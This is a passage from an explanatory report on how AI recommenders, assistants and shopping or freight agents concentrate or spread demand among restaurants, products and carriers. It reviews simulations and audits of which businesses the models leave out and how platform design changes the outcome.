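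Every recommender spread each person's visits more evenly over the places they went. In New York, MultiVAE, a neural network, had the largest effect, cutting the average person's Gini coefficient from about 0.2 to 0.09 at full adoption. But it also concentrated visits across the city, raising the Gini across all venues by about 47%, to 0.7. UserKNN also raised the venue Gini sharply, while LightGCN lowered it slightly at partial adoption but not at full adoption. Only ItemKNN consistently lowered it, by about 7% at full adoption. Results in Tokyo were similar.

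The new places that people tried were often the same popular ones. The most popular tenth of New York's venues accounted for 33% of all person-venue pairings in the original data and 57% of the new pairings in the MultiVAE simulation. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first covers every place people went and the second covers only places new to them.

These simulations had no capacity limits and no control run in which the model was trained only once, so they measure the effect of following more recommendations, not of retraining. When Mauro and colleagues retrained MultiVAE daily instead of weekly, the effects were similar but somewhat weaker. Discarding the oldest visits instead of keeping them all made almost no difference. This is some evidence that the four-month memory in Weng and colleagues' simulation isn't the main problem, but three months may be too short for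 old data to lose its influence.

ItemKNN was the mildest option in both projects. It had a slight benefit in New York, but three years of full adoption in Boston left venues with a Gini coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for residents' real visits.

The gain in personal variety may also be less lasting than it looks, because Mauro and colleagues compare adoption rates over the same period. In the shopping and music simulations of *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, the adoption rate mainly affected how varied people's choices were at first and did not prevent the later decline.

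### When personal recommendations spread demand

A field experiment with real people found the opposite pattern. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) studied 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks, the app showed each of them ten podcasts. One group saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country, while the other saw podcasts chosen for each person based on their music listening.

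Personal recommendations increased podcast plays by 29%. Among people who played any podcasts, the variety of categories each person played was 11.5% lower, while differences between people grew by 6%. Plays also spread over more podcasts, and the Gini coefficient across the top 1,000 fell from 0.692 to 0.642. The personal lists attracted extra listeners, so the comparison of individual variety is partly between different people. But Holtz and colleagues also found that variety fell when they estimated the effect on people who would have listened either way.

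The Spotify and New York results may differ largely because the recommenders replaced different things. On Spotify, personal lists replaced popularity lists, which had been sending people of the same age, gender and country to the same ten podcasts. In New York, recommendations replaced people's own choices, often of places they already knew. A fleet of agents could therefore spread customers across more restaurants if its users had been relying on a top-ten list, but concentrate them if they had been going to their local places. The studies also measured individual variety differently, Holtz and colleagues by category and Mauro and colleagues by venue.

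The experiment also had no feedback loop, because Spotify prepared both sets of recommendations beforehand and did not update them during the two weeks. The result shows that personalisation can spread demand at first, but not whether retraining would later reverse that. Holtz and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier retail experiment, in which recommendations reduced overall variety without reducing individual variety.

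### What an unvisited restaurant means

A restaurant can count as unvisited in Weng and colleagues' simulation without having closed. Each area has between 65,525 and 290,977 other people in the data, whose real visits continue unchanged. The researchers include these people when measuring income mixing but not when deciding whether a venue is unvisited, so a restaurant could be busy with them every night and still count as unvisited. The simulation also has no rents, price changes or new openings.

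The small sample can make partial losses look total. Suppose a restaurant serves 2,000 meals in three months and simulated residents account for one in a thousand. It would get two simulated visits on average, with about a 14% chance of none. If the fleet halved the restaurant's trade, the average would fall to one visit and the chance of none would rise to 37%. Many restaurants losing half their trade could therefore produce a large rise in the unvisited share. Losses of that size would still close many restaurants, but the unvisited share doesn't measure how much trade each one lost.

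A small sample also makes it easier for a restaurant to drop out through bad luck. With a real fleet of millions of users, an open restaurant would seldom go four months without a recorded visit. Quiet restaurants might instead stay near the bottom of the ranking, with a few customers and some chance of recovery.

The capacity rule may add to the problem. Each venue's weekly limit is a multiple of its real visits from these residents, so a venue has no capacity in weeks when none of them actually went there, which would happen most often to quiet restaurants. The control has the same rule. Weng and colleagues also varied the limit in Boston, including a run with no limit, and UserKNN still left the most venues unvisited and ItemKNN the fewest, except at the extreme settings.

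Full adoption matters more. Suppose the residents being simulated actually visited a restaurant four times in three months, but the recommender never lists it. At full adoption, the restaurant loses all four visits. If people follow the recommender on 75% of trips, each visit has a one in four chance of going ahead, and the chance of losing all four is about 32%. At 25% adoption, it is 0.4%. Any surviving visit also goes into the training data and can put the restaurant back on the lists. Weng and colleagues found that lower adoption left fewer Boston venues unvisited under every algorithm. The headline range of 21% to 71% is therefore a poor forecast for a city where people follow the fleet's recommendations only some of the time.

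The results are also hard to apply directly to AI assistants, a case Weng and colleagues leave for future work. Audits already show that assistants built on language models expose venues unevenly across neighbourhoods, but these assistants may rely more on reviews and web pages than on a log of visits. A restaurant with no recent customers could keep appearing in answers as long as its old reviews stay online, while a busy new one might go unmentioned for months.

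## Checking which businesses AI assistants leave out

Visit logs are private, but anyone can ask an AI assistant where to eat. Outsiders can therefore audit an assistant without seeing how it works. They send it many requests, record the businesses it names, and compare them with a list of the businesses it could have named.

### How to run an audit

An audit starts with a list of businesses, because without one nobody can count those the assistant never recommends. The list should come from a source other than the assistant, such as a licence register or a map service. The requests should vary as real ones do, in both what people need and how they phrase it. For example, someone planning a date and someone feeding a toddler want different restaurants, and each could ask in several ways. The auditor sends each request several times, since an assistant's answers are partly random.

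Next, the auditor matches the names in the answers to the list. An assistant might write "Luca's" for a business listed as "Trattoria Luca". A strict matching rule would count the trattoria as left out, while a loose one might count a mention of a different Luca's as a mention of the trattoria.

Suppose a town has 100 restaurants and an assistant names three per answer on average. Ten well-known restaurants each have a 25% chance of appearing in any answer, another 25 each have a 2% chance, and the remaining 65 never appear. A restaurant with a 2% chance will be missing from all of n answers with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% for 10 answers and 13% for 100. The share of restaurants that the audit reports as never named depends on both the list and the number of answers:

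| List | 1 answer | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 busiest restaurants, including all 35 that can appear | 94% | 72% | 37% | 30% |
| All 100 restaurants | 97% | 86% | 68% | 65% |
| All 100, plus 100 food stalls that never appear | 98.5% | 93% | 84% | 82.5% |

The share of businesses that an AI assistant appears to leave out can change with the list of businesses checked and the number of answers collected, even if the assistant stays the same. An audit should therefore report both alongside the share. It should also report how often each business appears, because one mention in 1,000 answers will bring in hardly any customers.

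### Five models in 304 neighbourhoods

*Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026) audited five models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. For each of 304 neighbourhoods, the researchers asked for ten restaurants within 5 km, and repeated the request for 320 imaginary customers who differed in age, sex, income and whether they were locals or visitors. On average, 94.2% of the food venues in the area never appeared in a model's answers.

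Some of the omissions come from the study's design. A model could name at most 3,200 places per neighbourhood, including repeats, while the list covered every food or coffee venue within 5 km. The omission rate was higher where the list was longer. The researchers also sent each prompt only once, with the model's randomness set to zero, and no prompt mentioned a cuisine or an occasion. More varied requests would probably have turned up more places.

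Newer models left out somewhat fewer venues. The share left out fell from 97.7% with GPT-4o-mini to 91.1% with GPT-6 Luna, and from 95.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 90.4% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Web search did not reduce GPT-6 Luna's share in any of the five cities, and significantly increased it in three.

To test whether the models left places out because they didn't know them, Chen and colleagues gave them a list of 100 real venues, drawn at random from each area, and told them to choose ten. A model still never picked 41.5% of the venues for any of the 320 customers. Random choice would have missed almost none.

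Chen and colleagues conclude that the problem lies partly in how models choose restaurants, so better data alone won't solve it. But the prompt contained only names and addresses. A model with no other information about a restaurant has little reason to choose it, so missing knowledge could explain part of the result. A test that also supplied menus, prices and ratings would better separate the two explanations.

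The number of Yelp reviews was the best predictor of whether a model ever picked a venue. An increase of one standard deviation in reviews raised the odds by 39%, while the same increase in star rating raised them by only 2%. Venues suggested to the highest-income customers had 37% fewer real visits than those suggested to the lowest-income ones, so an audit that uses only one customer profile can be misleading.

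### Every café in two parts of Bali

The most complete list so far comes from Bali, where Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, used Google's map data to list 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars around Canggu and Ubud. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, all with web search, then answered 96 requests from eight kinds of customer, such as a remote worker looking for a quiet café. They gave 2,208 answers over seven days and never recommended 85.6% of the venues.

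Norly funded and conducted the study. The company sells review-management and AI-visibility tools to hospitality businesses, so it benefits if owners worry about being left out. Pitenin publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data, and published results that don't help sell such tools.

A shortage of answers can't explain the result, because the assistants made 9,791 recommendations, about two per venue, and random choices would have missed only about 13% of venues. The share left out depends more on which list of venues is used. Among venues with at least 50 Google ratings, 72.6% got no recommendation. On a broader list of about 9,400 places, which would include many small food stalls, at least 92.6% got none.

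More requests could only lower the 85.6% figure, though Pitenin describes it as a minimum because the assistants would almost certainly never recommend the places missing from the list. When Pitenin repeated 16 of the requests two weeks later, only 47% of the venues that appeared in either period appeared in both, so further rounds would probably have added new venues.

The 85.6% also isn't directly comparable with the American 94.2%, because it counts only venues that all four assistants left out, while the American figure is an average for one model at a time.

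Venues with their own website had 1.92 times the odds of appearing in an answer, after accounting for the other factors. For a café with a 1% chance, that would mean a rise to about 1.9%. One standard deviation more reviews multiplied the odds by 1.64, and listed prices and mentions elsewhere on the web also helped. Star rating had no detectable link with whether a venue appeared, but higher-rated venues were more likely to come first among those in the same answer.

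Pitenin suggests that a web search first finds places that have plenty written about them, and the model then ranks them by rating. The study's findings are correlations, and a well-run café may have a website along with other advantages that the study didn't measure. The study also comes from a company that sells review management, which has a commercial interest in finding that reviews matter.

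Correcting name-matching errors changed one of the study's conclusions. A listing on Foursquare had at first appeared to raise a venue's odds by 70%, but the matching program had made more mistakes with venues that weren't on Foursquare. The effect disappeared after Pitenin corrected the matching.

Name matching may also explain some of the difference in how often the models seemed to invent restaurants. In the American audit, 31.1% of the names matched no real venue, and Chen and colleagues counted them all as inventions. In Bali, 19.7% of mentions had no match at first, but web checks showed that many were other names for listed venues. Only one name, mentioned ten times, was probably invented. The Bali assistants also had web search, which most of the American tests did not use. Out-of-date information was a more common problem in Bali, where the assistants recommended permanently closed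 venues 93 times.

### Evidence against a few big winners

No venue dominated the recommendations in Bali. The most recommended, a coffee shop in Ubud, received 1.9% of them, and the top 25 venues together received 28.5%. The Gini coefficient was 0.67 among the 689 venues with at least one recommendation, and rises to about 0.95 when the 4,087 venues with none are included, for the same reason that dropping the empty cafés lowered it in the five-café example. Pitenin had no data on visits, so nobody can tell from this study whether the assistants concentrate business more than diners already did.

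The assistants also disagreed with one another. Any two shared between 10 and 14 of their top 20 venues, and only eight venues were in all four lists. Even the same assistant often changed its answer when given the same request twice. The share of names that appeared in both answers, out of all the names in either, averaged from 22% for Claude to 45% for Gemini. This variation spreads customers out. It also means an owner who checks one answer from one assistant learns very little.

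Assistants that disagree about their favourites can still leave out the same businesses. In the American test with fixed lists, 18.8% of the venues appeared in none of the five models' answers. If the models' omissions had been independent, the figure would have been 2.0%.

Chen and colleagues also estimated what would happen if 10% of dining decisions followed the models. The change in a venue's visits is

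0.10 × (share of recommendations − share of real visits) × all visits in the neighbourhood

In a neighbourhood with 100,000 visits a year, a restaurant with 1% of visits and 3% of recommendations would gain 200 visits. On average, independent restaurants would gain about $14,300 a year each, while a McDonald's would lose about $42,400, so the models could help small businesses compete with chains. But under the formula, any restaurant the models never recommend, including an independent, would lose a tenth of its visits. The formula also doesn't account for capacity, so it can assign a popular restaurant more customers than it has room for.

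### Why one audit can't show a loop

An audit records what an assistant recommends at one time, and different histories can produce the same result. The assistants in Bali favour cafés with many reviews. Those reviews may have been written by customers who came because of earlier recommendations, or they may equally date from before anyone used an assistant to choose a café.

The two-week retest in Bali found no drift. Answers from the two periods were about as similar as repeated answers from the same week. This is some evidence against a very fast loop, but two weeks is too short for most cafés to gain many reviews or for companies to release new models. In the American audit, newer models left out fewer venues than older ones, although improvements in the models could have hidden a loop.

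To look for a feedback loop, an auditor would have to repeat the audit for a year or more with the same list, requests and matching rules. The auditor could then check whether recommended cafés gain reviews faster than similar cafés that the assistants left out. An experiment would give stronger evidence. A city could offer free websites to a random half of the cafés that lack one, then check whether those cafés get more recommendations, and then more customers and reviews.

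### From recommendations to reviews and back

Chen and colleagues describe how a loop could form. Recommended venues attract more customers, who leave more reviews and other traces online, and those traces make another recommendation more likely. Pitenin cites research that gives evidence for one step, finding that an assistant's recommendation raised searches for a brand by 4.3 percentage points among people who had not previously engaged with it. Neither audit tracked venues through the whole loop.

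The loop could be weak. Suppose a café has 10% more reviews than its rival, which brings it 5% more recommendations, and a fifth of its customers come through the assistant. It then gets about 1% more customers and 1% more new reviews. The loop gain, which is the lead in new reviews divided by the lead in existing reviews, is only 0.1. Even if every customer came through the assistant, the gain would be 0.5 and the lead would still fade, but slowly, since old reviews stay online. The gain could exceed 1 near the cut-off for a short list, where a few extra reviews may decide whether a café appears.

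Retraining on visit data creates a feedback loop only if customers follow the recommendations, but a loop can form through web pages even if they don't. A travel writer might ask an assistant for the ten best cafés in Ubud and publish the answer as an article. The assistant can find that article in its next search and treat it as independent support. Regional guides and travel blogs were among the sources that the Bali assistants cited most.

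Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this kind of loop in *RAG Collapse*. They work for Graphite, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises businesses on becoming more visible in AI search. They started with real pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI search had cited. In each round, a model answered a question ten times using the available pages, then turned one or more answers into new articles. The researchers added these articles to the collection or replaced original pages with them. For questions comparing businesses or products, they defined collapse as all ten answers naming exactly the same ones.

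Across all designs and question types, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. The most realistic design kept the original pages and used a search tool to choose among old and new ones. In its largest test, with 742 comparison questions, the share in collapse rose from 7% to 74%. Answers did not collapse in control runs without the new articles.

A single article could be enough to cause collapse. In the design that replaced one page per round, the share of comparison questions in collapse rose from 3% to about 23% after the first replacement. Models cited articles based on their own answers 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human-written ones. The gap remained large among pages with top scores for relevance, organisation and directness.

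Names that appeared in few of the original answers were the most likely to disappear, but 7% to 10% of the names that appeared in every original answer also disappeared. When Druck and Smith ran one question nine times, different names remained each time, much as different songs succeeded in the parallel Music Lab markets.

Collapse is less likely on the real web than in the simulation, where nobody published new human-written pages and every new article answered exactly the question under test. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* notes that the study doesn't prove collapse is already happening in real AI search. An AI detector classed 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited in June 2026 as AI-generated, up from 38.9% in January, but Druck and Smith couldn't identify which pages repeated ChatGPT's own answers. The AI-written share of new online articles has stayed near 50% for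 more than a year, according to another Graphite analysis in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

### Listings rewritten for AI readers

Businesses can also change what assistants read. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) studied more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They asked GPT-5-mini to select or reject each listing, then measured how well another model could predict that decision from the text. They used a sample with equal numbers of selections and rejections, so text scores one bit if it fully determines the decision and zero if it doesn't help predict it.

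Listings from before ChatGPT's release scored 0.645 bits, and later ones scored 0.143 bits more, which is 40% of the possible increase. The score jumped soon after the release, then declined, and started climbing again when ChatGPT became able to search live listings in late 2024. Human buyers found the newer listings about as informative as the old ones. When the researchers had GPT-5-mini rephrase old listings, the score rose by only 0.019 bits, so sellers using AI to write doesn't fully explain the change. Art and collectibles, whose buyers may dislike AI involvement, showed no clear change.

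A higher score means the AI's decision is more predictable, so the score can also rise when a bad listing becomes easier to reject. The data don't show why sellers changed their text either. Some may have deliberately written for AI, while others may have copied successful competitors. Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite*, a summary from the researchers' business school, reports that sellers were already discussing in online forums how to optimise for automation.

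Sellers who adapt to the AI may get more reviews. Among newer listings that the AI would select, one more bit was associated with 15.5% more reviews, after accounting for the seller and the listing's age. If those reviews make later recommendations more likely, as the restaurant audits suggest, sellers who adapt early could build a lead. Frey and Ethayarajh did not test whether reviews have this effect, and Etsy sellers can rewrite a listing more easily than a restaurant can change its reputation.

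Restaurants and shops can influence ChatGPT more directly through the business profiles that OpenAI introduced in November 2026. ChatGPT may use the details they enter in its answers, according to OpenAI's *Businesses in ChatGPT*. The service also reports mentions, profile views and clicks, according to Schwartz's *Businesses in ChatGPT Now Live* (2026). If the restaurants in a town pooled their mention counts, they could compare their exposure in real conversations with the results of an audit that uses invented requests.

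## Testing AI agents that choose and buy

An audit of recommendations doesn't cover what people then do with them. If an agent also makes the purchase, a tester can put it in an artificial shop, change one thing at a time and count what it buys. Researchers have also run simulated markets with dozens of agents to see what happens when they all try to buy from the same seller.

### Eight products on a page

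Researchers built ACES, a mock online shop, to test shopping agents. Each page shows eight products of one kind, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four, with prices, star ratings and numbers of reviews. The agent gets a screenshot and a request to choose a good product for a typical person, then adds one to the basket. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times in each of eight product categories, shuffling the products' positions every time. They ran the tests in August and September 2025, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have replaced.

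The agents often bought mostly the same few products, while others sold nothing. This concentration comes from the models' own preferences rather than feedback, because no agent knew what any other had bought and nothing carried over from one trial to the next. Those preferences may partly reflect real differences between the products. The request contained no personal details, so agents that know their users' tastes would probably spread their purchases more widely.

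The order of the products strongly affected which ones the agents bought, even though an agent can easily read a whole page. The researchers randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, labels and number of reviews, and estimated the effect of each change. The table shows the estimated effects on a product that the agent would otherwise buy 10% of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
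|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Cut the price by 10% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" label | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Add a "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |

The agents saw all eight products in one screenshot, so scrolling can't explain the top row's advantage. The positions that increased sales also differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Moving it to the top left corner instead raised the rate by only half as much. Product order still affected choices when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list. Telling the agents to ignore position made no measurable difference to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and it weakened but did not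 eliminate the effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Agents' preference for certain positions on a page can feed a popularity loop if the shop puts bestsellers in the top row, but it doesn't concentrate sales if the shop shuffles the page for every visitor. An "Overall Pick" label could also feed a loop if the shop gives it to bestsellers.

### When the model changes

Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version during the project, so the researchers could compare the two on the same products. The best-selling brands of office lamp and toilet paper changed. A Fitbit watch lost 25 percentage points of market share and a Kenmore washing machine lost nearly 26, although neither product had changed. The preview version was slightly less likely to choose products in the top row, but with the final version, a place there raised a product's odds of a sale by about 80%.

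Suppose shoppers buy 10,000 fitness watches a month, and agents running on this model make 5% of those purchases. If one watch's share of the agents' purchases falls by 25 percentage points, it loses 125 sales a month. If the agents made half of all purchases, it would lose 1,250.

The owner of that watch brand could easily blame a rival's price cut or a feedback loop. Timing helps distinguish a model update from a loop, since an update can move sales in many categories on the same day, while a loop usually builds over several rounds. But the seller needs to know when the model changed, and the model's name doesn't always show that. When the researchers repeated their tests about seven weeks later, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 behaved much as before, but Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the top row more strongly.

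An update can also end a lead that a loop has built, because the new model may choose a different product. The old favourite may keep some of its advantage if the new model reads the reviews the product collected under the old model.

### Fifty shippers and twenty carriers

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many people or firms rely on the same model, or on models that choose alike. It can leave a group worse off even if the shared model is better than anything each member could use alone.

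Current models still agree on some favourites. Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026) compared product recommendations from seven combinations of model and software in 161 categories. All seven had the same first choice in 28 categories, though in some cases that may be because it was the best product. The tracker also found that models tended to recommend their own company's coding agent, so some of the disagreement between them may come from favouritism.

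ACES has unlimited stock, so a popular product can sell to every agent. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulates a freight market in which a popular carrier can run out of trucks. Fifty AI agents each arrange one shipment a day for thirty days, choosing among twenty carriers. Each agent sees the carriers' prices, customer ratings, sizes and specialty scores, along with its own last five shipments. Ten agents put cost first, ten reliability, ten capacity and ten specialty, while the other ten weigh everything equally. The standard runs use OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini.

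The agent ranks three carriers, and the platform offers the load to each in turn until one has room. If all three are full, the load stays behind and the shipper bears a delay cost. Each carrier then adjusts its price for the next day:

next price = price × (1 + 0.1 × (tons requested / capacity − 1))

A carrier with room for 60 tons raises its price by 10% if it gets requests for 120 tons and cuts it by 5% if it gets requests for only 30. Requests include loads the carrier turned away. Prices can't exceed 1.5 per ton per unit of distance, and delivery is worth 1.2 to the shipper.

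### One favourite from day one to day thirty

In one run, 37 of the 50 agents made the same carrier their first choice on day one. An average load weighs 16 tons, so they asked it to carry about 590 tons. Even the largest carriers can take only 70 tons a day, so the carrier had to turn away almost nine-tenths of the freight. Its price reached the ceiling by day 13, and by the end of the month only about 12% of agents still put it first.

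That 12% is still about six requests a day, or 96 tons, which is more than any carrier can handle. So the favourite probably stayed full all month while charging far more than it had at the start, and it may have lost very little business even though it lost most of its requests.

Across five runs, the three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on day one and about 42% at the end of the month. Random choice would have given them 18%. The 42% figure comes from a running record that gives older choices less weight, so it still partly reflects the high concentration of early choices.

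The favourite differed between runs because each run had a new set of carriers. In one set, the favourite was the cheapest of the highly reliable, established carriers. Agents using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash also chose it more often than any other carrier on day one.

Ratings could have created a feedback loop, since only carriers that get work receive new reviews. To test this, Ezaki and colleagues ran ten markets with ratings frozen at their starting values and ten matched markets with live ratings. This is the same kind of test as stopping the retraining of a restaurant recommender. The top three carriers ended with 43% of first choices when ratings were frozen and 46% when they were live, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that shared preferences caused most of the crowding, although ten runs per condition could miss an effect of up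 to about ten points. Poor reliability also never delayed a delivery in this market, so agents lost nothing by ignoring the ratings.

Ezaki and colleagues attribute the later spread of demand mainly to carriers turning loads away, and its speed to prices. When they cut the price response to a fifth of its normal strength, the favourite's share of first choices still fell to around 15%, but more slowly. This doesn't fully separate the two causes, because even at this setting a carrier with three times as many requests as it can handle raises its price by 4% a day, enough to triple it within a month. A run with fixed prices would be a better test.

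Some markets stayed much more concentrated than average. In one, the favourite carrier kept 58% to 68% of first choices among agents that put reliability, capacity or specialty first, and four carriers ended the month with none. A high price drives away only the agents that care about cost, and in this market those that put cost first had all gone elsewhere.

### Why newcomers still got work

A carrier with no ratings might get no work and so never earn any ratings, which is known as the cold-start problem. In this market, newcomers got work because the established carriers couldn't carry everything. Total capacity was only 1.3 times expected demand, so an average day's freight filled about three-quarters of the trucks. Once the favourites were full, loads went to second and third choices, and agents looking for low prices tried cheap carriers with few or no reviews.

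One of these carriers had a true reliability of 0.90 but started with a rating of 0.25, based on four unlucky reviews. It carried 81 loads during the month and finished with a rating of 0.84.

In Weng and colleagues' simulation, capacity limits did not protect quiet restaurants in the same way, probably because those restaurants had so little of the city's capacity that the others could take most of their customers. In the freight market, even the smallest carrier had about 3% of total capacity, so shippers could not easily do without several small carriers at once.

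Shippers paid heavily for this spread of demand. The average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96, and their surplus, the value of delivery minus what they paid, fell by half. With about nine loads in ten delivered and a delay cost of 0.3 for each of the others, the surplus per load at the end was roughly

0.9 × (1.2 − 0.96) − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.19

By the last week of the run with the 37 first choices, agents that put reliability first were paying 1.48 for deliveries worth 1.2. Their instructions were to avoid delivery problems but did not include the value of a delivery. A real company would presumably notice and set a limit.

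### Showing agents which carriers have room

Ezaki and colleagues then changed what the platform showed its agents, or which models the agents used, and compared the results with ten unchanged markets.

| Change | Top three's final share of first choices | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | |
| Show each carrier's remaining capacity | 29% | Yes |
| Mix agents from three vendors | 41% | No |
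| Keep the list in a fixed order | 42% | No |
| Show each carrier's recent popularity | 44% | No |

Showing remaining capacity, updated after every booking, cut concentration by about a third and raised shippers' surplus from 0.19 to 0.41. If a carrier has room for 60 tons and the first four shippers each book 15, the fifth sees that it is full and chooses another. On day one, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of first choices was 1,100 with this information and 3,100 without it, equivalent to about nine equal carriers instead of three. Almost no loads were left unshipped.

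Updating the figure only once a day might have sent many agents to the same empty carrier, much as drivers crowd onto the road that was faster in the previous period.

Shippers seem to have gained partly at the carriers' expense, although Ezaki and colleagues say that this was not the whole explanation, because more loads reached their destination. In their figures, total surplus (the carriers' profits plus the shippers' surplus) rose by 0.13 per load, while the shippers gained 0.22. The carriers must therefore have lost about 0.09, or two-fifths of the shippers' gain.

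The gain also depends on how carriers set prices. In this market, carriers raise prices when they have to turn away requests, and agents that can see which carriers are full stop sending them requests. A carrier that fills its trucks without turning anyone away keeps its price the same. A real carrier that sells out every morning might raise its price anyway, and then shippers would gain less.

Mixing vendors had little effect on concentration because the agents shared a favourite. With all twenty carriers listed, the top three drew about 43% of first choices in the first five GPT markets, 51% with Gemini and between 25% and 31% with Claude. The average is about 41%, the same as in the mixed market. If each vendor's agents had preferred different carriers, the mixed market should have been less concentrated than the average.

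The list-order result seems to conflict with ACES, where position had a large effect. This may be partly because the two tests measure different things. A fixed order could help whichever carriers are at the top of the list without changing the leading three's share. The freight agents also used newer models. With only five markets per change, a moderate effect from either fixing the order or showing popularity is still possible. The effect on the leading three's share could be anywhere from an 11-point drop to a 3-point rise for fixing the order, and from a 9-point drop to a 5-point rise for showing popularity.

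### How many carriers to show

In the standard market, every agent sees all twenty carriers. Ezaki and colleagues also tried lists of 3, 5, 10 and 15 carriers, drawn at random for each load. With GPT agents, the top three carriers' final share stayed between 26% and 31% for lists of up to ten, then rose to 40% with fifteen and 43% with twenty. Shippers' surplus fell as the lists grew.

Short lists limit crowding because they often leave out the favourite. With three carriers per list, the favourite appeared only 15% of the time. Agents that saw it chose it 57% of the time, so about 9% of all agents chose it. With twenty carriers per list, every agent saw the favourite, so its overall share rose to 14% even though agents that saw it were less likely to choose it.

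The researchers replayed the agents' day-one preferences with different lists and fixed prices and ratings to see how much of the rise came from the lists alone. The top three's share rose from 44% with three carriers to 80% with twenty. The real markets ended far below those levels because capacity and prices spread out the demand.

These lists were random, so each agent saw different carriers. Other short lists may not be safe. A list of the ten most popular carriers, for example, would give every agent the same options and exclude the other ten. It is also unclear whether the turning point is ten carriers or half of those available, which matters to a platform with thousands.

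Claude agents stayed dispersed at every list length, although they had the same favourite on day one. The random lists can't explain this, since all three vendors' agents got lists drawn in the same way. Ezaki and colleagues did not find the cause. They mention the possibility that models use information less reliably when a prompt is long, but testing this would require varying the list's length while keeping each carrier's chance of appearing the same. The result covers only one small Claude model with one prompt, so it may not hold for other models or prompts.

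Even the GPT agents were far from identical. When a fixed formula replaced the language models and ranked carriers the same way for every shipper, shippers found trucks for only 23% of loads in the market with full lists. They all asked for the same three carriers, and three average carriers have room for only about a fifth of a day's freight.

### Expert services without a capacity limit

A customer often can't tell whether a mechanic did the right repair, or whether the car needed it. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates such services with four sellers and four customers, all using GPT-5.1, over sixteen rounds. Each customer has either a small or a large problem but doesn't know which. A cheap treatment fixes only small problems, and an expensive one fixes both. Sellers set prices, and customers choose a seller or stay out of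 the market.

When the AI agents had no special instructions about whose interests to serve, sellers with any customers in a round had about three on average. In an earlier experiment with people, the average was about 1.5, which is close to what random choice would produce if all four customers bought. The AI customers mostly chose the cheapest seller. They paid less than people had, but sellers planned to give the cheap treatment for almost every large problem. In the basic version of the market, customers earned an average of 1.61 per round, hardly more than the 1.60 they would have earned by staying out.

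Several rules could explain why this market stayed concentrated while demand in the freight market spread out.

| Rule | Freight | Expert services |
|---|---|---|
| How many customers a seller can serve | About two to four average loads a day | All of them |
| Prices | Rise automatically when requests exceed capacity | Sellers choose them each round |
| Customers' aims | Five different priorities | The same for everyone |
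| Information about past service | Public ratings | None, or each customer's own experience |

Capacity is probably the most important difference between the two simulations. If each expert could serve only two customers per round, the average could not exceed two, even if all the customers preferred the same one. With no limit, the cheapest expert can serve all four customers without making any of them wait or pay more. But the simulations differ in so many ways that nobody can yet say how much each rule contributes. Rerunning the expert market with only a capacity limit added would help.

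Separate memories may also spread customers out. In half of the versions, each customer could recognise individual sellers and remember its own experiences with them. This lowered the average number of customers per active seller in seven of eight comparisons between matching versions, probably because customers with different experiences have different favourites. A fleet that pooled those experiences could remove this variety, even if sharing them helped its users avoid bad sellers.

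Erlei and Meub's measure describes one round at a time, so it doesn't show whether any seller kept a lasting lead.

### What sellers might do

The freight carriers follow a fixed pricing formula, never rewrite their descriptions and can't leave the market. The experts choose their own prices but don't advertise or talk to customers. Real sellers have more options, some of which could change the results.

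The ACES researchers tested one of them by giving a GPT-4.1 agent a product's features and its rivals' sales figures, and asking it to rewrite the product's title without inventing anything. In a quarter of the tests, one rewrite significantly changed the product's market share, sometimes by more than 20 points. A new title for a desk mat raised its share by 21.8 points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer, but by only 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and by too little to detect with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only one of the eight sellers rewrote its title in each test. If all of them did, the gains might cancel out, or the market might settle on a new favourite.

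Sellers might also charge each buyer a different price. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI agent discuss headphones with an AI seller on behalf of imaginary customers. The agent knew about each customer's life and work but had no dollar budget. A separate model then read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay. Its estimates rose almost exactly in line with the amounts the customers were meant to be willing to pay, which ranged from $50 to $500, and were off by $48 on average. When the agent had a dollar budget and instructions to keep it secret, the estimates followed the true amounts much less closely.

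Alavi and Nozari tested whether a seller could learn this, but not whether sellers would use it. If they did, a crowded carrier could raise prices only for the shippers most willing to pay and keep them low for the rest. It would then lose fewer customers over price, and demand might stay more concentrated than in the freight simulation.

The buyers are unrealistic too. All fifty freight agents share one prompt and differ only in their stated priority, so Ezaki and colleagues treat the day-one crowding as an upper bound. Real companies would add their own contracts, tools and spending limits. But if millions of people used the same assistant with its default settings, the result could be close to the simulated case.

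### A test for a new agent

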